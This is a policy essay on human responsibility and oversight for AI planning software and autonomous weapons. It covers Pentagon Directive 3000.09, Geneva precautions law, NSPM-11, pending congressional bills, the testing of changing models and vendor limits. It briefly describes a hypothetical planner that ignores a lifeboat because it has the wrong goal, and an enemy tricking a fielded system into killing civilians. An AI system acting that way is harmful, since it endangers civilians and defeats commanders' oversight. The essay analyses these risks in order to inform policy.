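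The definition exposes such faults better than the directive does, but it is hard to use as a rule. Tracking requires someone to decide whose reasons count when the officer, her government and the fishermen want different things. One well-informed designer thousands of miles away could satisfy the tracing condition even if the officer understands very little. An inspector can check whether a weapon has a working abort command, but would struggle to check whether it responds to moral reasons.

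Countries have agreed on responsibility more readily than on control. In 2019, countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration affirming human responsibility, but the United States and China did not. None of these texts is a binding treaty or specifies what a person must know before approving a machine's plan.

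### Planning software outside the directive

Because Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, a program that only drafts plans can fall outside it. The House Armed Services Committee wants to change this. Its version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The text names operational planning, target development and the matching of weapons to targets.

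Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". In his view, an ordinary staff has many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. This slightly overstates the difference, because checking software can prove that a plan obeys written constraints, and staff officers can't always explain their own hunches. But a staff's specialists do give a commander independent checks, which disappear if one program replaces them all.

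William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, supports congressional oversight but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen the rules as the software improves. The House text is broad enough to give this worry some support. A fuel schedule can "materially influence" an attack, and reviewing it as thoroughly as a list of targets would take time that reviewers should spend on the targets.

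### What the law asks of someone with a machine's plan

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take certain precautions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. A program can't hold a legal duty, so these duties stay with the people who use it.

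Suppose the raiders belong to an enemy force in a war, so that the article applies. Before attacking, the officer's side must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not civilian;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians;
- refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage;
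- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

The force must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. When it can choose between several targets for a similar military advantage, it must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. There is time for almost no checks when a missile is three minutes away, but more when the target is a building that will still be there the next day. For the boat marked in red, a feasible check might be filming the deck with another drone. The planner's confidence figure is a weaker check because it comes from the same data as the mark, and a language model's explanation, however fluent, adds even less.

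The duty to choose less harmful methods affects what the planning software should display. If loudspeakers and low passes would probably turn the boats back, the officer has to consider them. Software that shows only the plan with the highest chance of success leaves out an option that the law may require her to weigh. The duty to cancel an attack also affects the weapon's design, because she needs a communications link to the weapon to call it off. A force that sends out weapons without such a link has to set limits beforehand on where and when they can fire, and at which targets.

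Software that collects the evidence in minutes makes more checks feasible, so a force with good software arguably has a duty to verify more than one without it. But if commanders use the time they save to attack ten times as many targets, each target may get less scrutiny. A commander might argue that the pace of the war made further checks impracticable, which is a stronger argument when the enemy sets the pace than when the commander does. That argument would be difficult to make about Minab, where the target was a building and staff reportedly had warnings that their information was old.

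Lawyers judge such decisions by the information that people had, or should reasonably have obtained, at the time. An officer who checked properly but was misled by a hidden fault has probably not broken Article 57. Even if someone did break it, a criminal conviction usually requires proof of intent or recklessness, and a hurried approval may not be enough to prove either. The state is still responsible under Article 91 of the protocol, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and may require it to pay compensation for violations. This fills part of the responsibility gap, because the state can owe the fisherman's family compensation even if they never identify a guilty programmer.

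### NSPM-11 and the rewriting of the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It also replaced an earlier national security memorandum on AI.

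The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 wording is still the public standard. Trump also ordered a classified annex by the same date, and some of the new rules may be in it.

The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to human-on-the-loop oversight. A passage on accountability keeps commanders responsible "at every level of command", but its obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The passage does not specify how to divide responsibility for a faulty attack plan.

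The administration argues for speed by saying that rivals are fielding such systems with little regard for human oversight, and that American rules have kept good technology from the people who need it. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) also cites surging demand and promises clear lines of accountability. The memorandum adds that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. This is the most important part of the case, because if a planner would catch errors that tired staffs now miss, every month of extra testing also leads to deaths it would have prevented. The argument depends on the planner being better than those staffs, which the Pentagon would find out by testing it.

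The administration asked for $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops unmanned vehicles and autonomous weapons, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). That is more than 240 times the previous figure of $225 million. Iran had been sending drones against American forces in the Persian Gulf, so there was real demand for these systems.

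Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in the Marine Corps, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of revising its autonomous weapons policy if the changes sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire on American or allied troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). An ally might also close its bases or airspace to American forces if a system killed its civilians, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into doing so.

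He asked, among other things, whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June. His argument is useful because it counts safety as part of military strength. A force gains little by fielding its planners a year earlier if it loses the airfields it flies from. But the memorandum did not order the Pentagon to weaken the directive, so whether he was right to worry depends on the text.

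*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

### What Congress has proposed

A directive that one administration can rewrite in 90 days is a weak guarantee, and several lawmakers want to put its main requirement into law. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* the day before Trump signed the memorandum. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added a Kelly amendment on the same subject to its defence bill, which it approved 18 to 9.

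The Pentagon must "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" under the committee's text, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This is stronger than the directive's design rule, because a weapon that merely allows judgement would no longer be enough. The Pentagon must also design and use the systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

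Those words are better read as requiring that the officer named for each plan have the time, information and authority that make it fair to hold her responsible. A lazy reader could take them to require only that an officer be named and left to take the blame. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that the provision was a step forward but warned that without further mechanisms it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

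Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate text would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. It would also ban using AI to monitor or target people inside the United States. The Senate text focuses on the use of force, whereas the House committee's text explicitly names planning. A committee summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* also lists a review process and a central record of incidents. If one headquarters finds that its planner counts cloudy water as searched, others could learn of it from the record before they make the same mistake.

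Two other proposals would be easier to enforce, but each would miss some of the failures seen off the coast. A bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would sort autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into two levels, according to the risk to life if a system fails to act as designed. The planner that ignored the lifeboat acted as designed but had the wrong goal, so a reviewer who considered only malfunctions might put it in the low-risk level.

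In July, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", with an exception for missile defence. Because of the "or", a person on the loop would probably satisfy this requirement. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. This second check would help when a model has misread an image. But the source also needs to be recent and independent, because an old database would meet the requirement and would have confirmed the error at Minab.

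None of this is settled. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the motion to take up the Senate's defence bill as withdrawn on 23 July, and Congress was still working on the annual bill in early December.

### Testing a planner that keeps changing

Someone who relies on a planner she can't inspect depends on the people who tested it. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests before use and new tests after changes to confirm that safety features still work. Approving a system once makes sense for a missile that stays the same for years, but a language model may change every month, and each version can bring new faults.

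To be fairly sure that fewer than one plan in 1,000 has a serious fault, testers need to see about 3,000 plans in a row without one. At 45 seconds each, an officer could check these in about 38 hours. Repeating the test for ten kinds of mission would take that officer more than nine weeks, and every new version would need the same testing again. The Pentagon wants to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, so it would need at least three full-time testers for this planner alone. It can afford them, but 45 seconds may not be enough to find a fault that looks sensible, and automatic checkers can find only the faults that somebody has written rules for.

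A headquarters can reduce the work by keeping one tested version for a whole campaign, or by letting a new version draft plans alongside the old one before anyone acts on the new version's plans. An approval could also name the version, mission types and data sources it covers, and expire when any of these changes. The officer would then know that an earlier version's good record in clear weather is not evidence of how a new version will perform.

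NSPM-11 helps with part of this problem by barring companies from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor could not, for example, quietly replace the model behind the planner. The memorandum also called for standard test methods within 120 days, and for a national test range if Congress funds it. These measures do little good without people to carry them out.

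Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 measures in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had prioritized other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that, according to officials, AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The audited projects included target recognition.

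The figures are for posts and paperwork, so they don't show that any particular planner is unsafe, but they weaken the argument that commanders can trust systems that others have tested. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations, since testing also teaches operators what a system can't do.

### Anthropic and the limits a vendor can set

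Companies that build the models also have views on their use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links the dispute to a clause in NSPM-11 that prohibits any company from having the ability to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

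On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers for AI on its classified networks, partly to support decisions in complex operations, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

The government has a good argument against a remote off switch. If a company disabled the planner in the fifth hour, the drones might stop guarding the crew, and the officer could hardly answer for the result. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A general who needs a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation has also lost part of the command they are accountable for.

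Refusing to sell a model for a certain use is different from switching it off during a mission. A developer may know from its own tests that its model identifies boats badly. A limit based on that knowledge is like a manufacturer's warning that an aircraft can't fly above a certain height, and a commander who overrides it takes on more of the responsibility. A limit based on the company's moral views is easier to dispute, although companies are generally free to decline work. Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons could be based on both kinds of reason.

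A contract is a poor way to settle such limits permanently, because another supplier may accept the use that the first one refused. The fisherman faces the same risk whichever company's model marked his boat in red. Congress can ban every supplier from supporting a use it considers unacceptable. For a use it considers acceptable, the developer should still have to disclose the faults it knows about, and someone in the chain of command should have to accept responsibility for them in writing before the drones take off.
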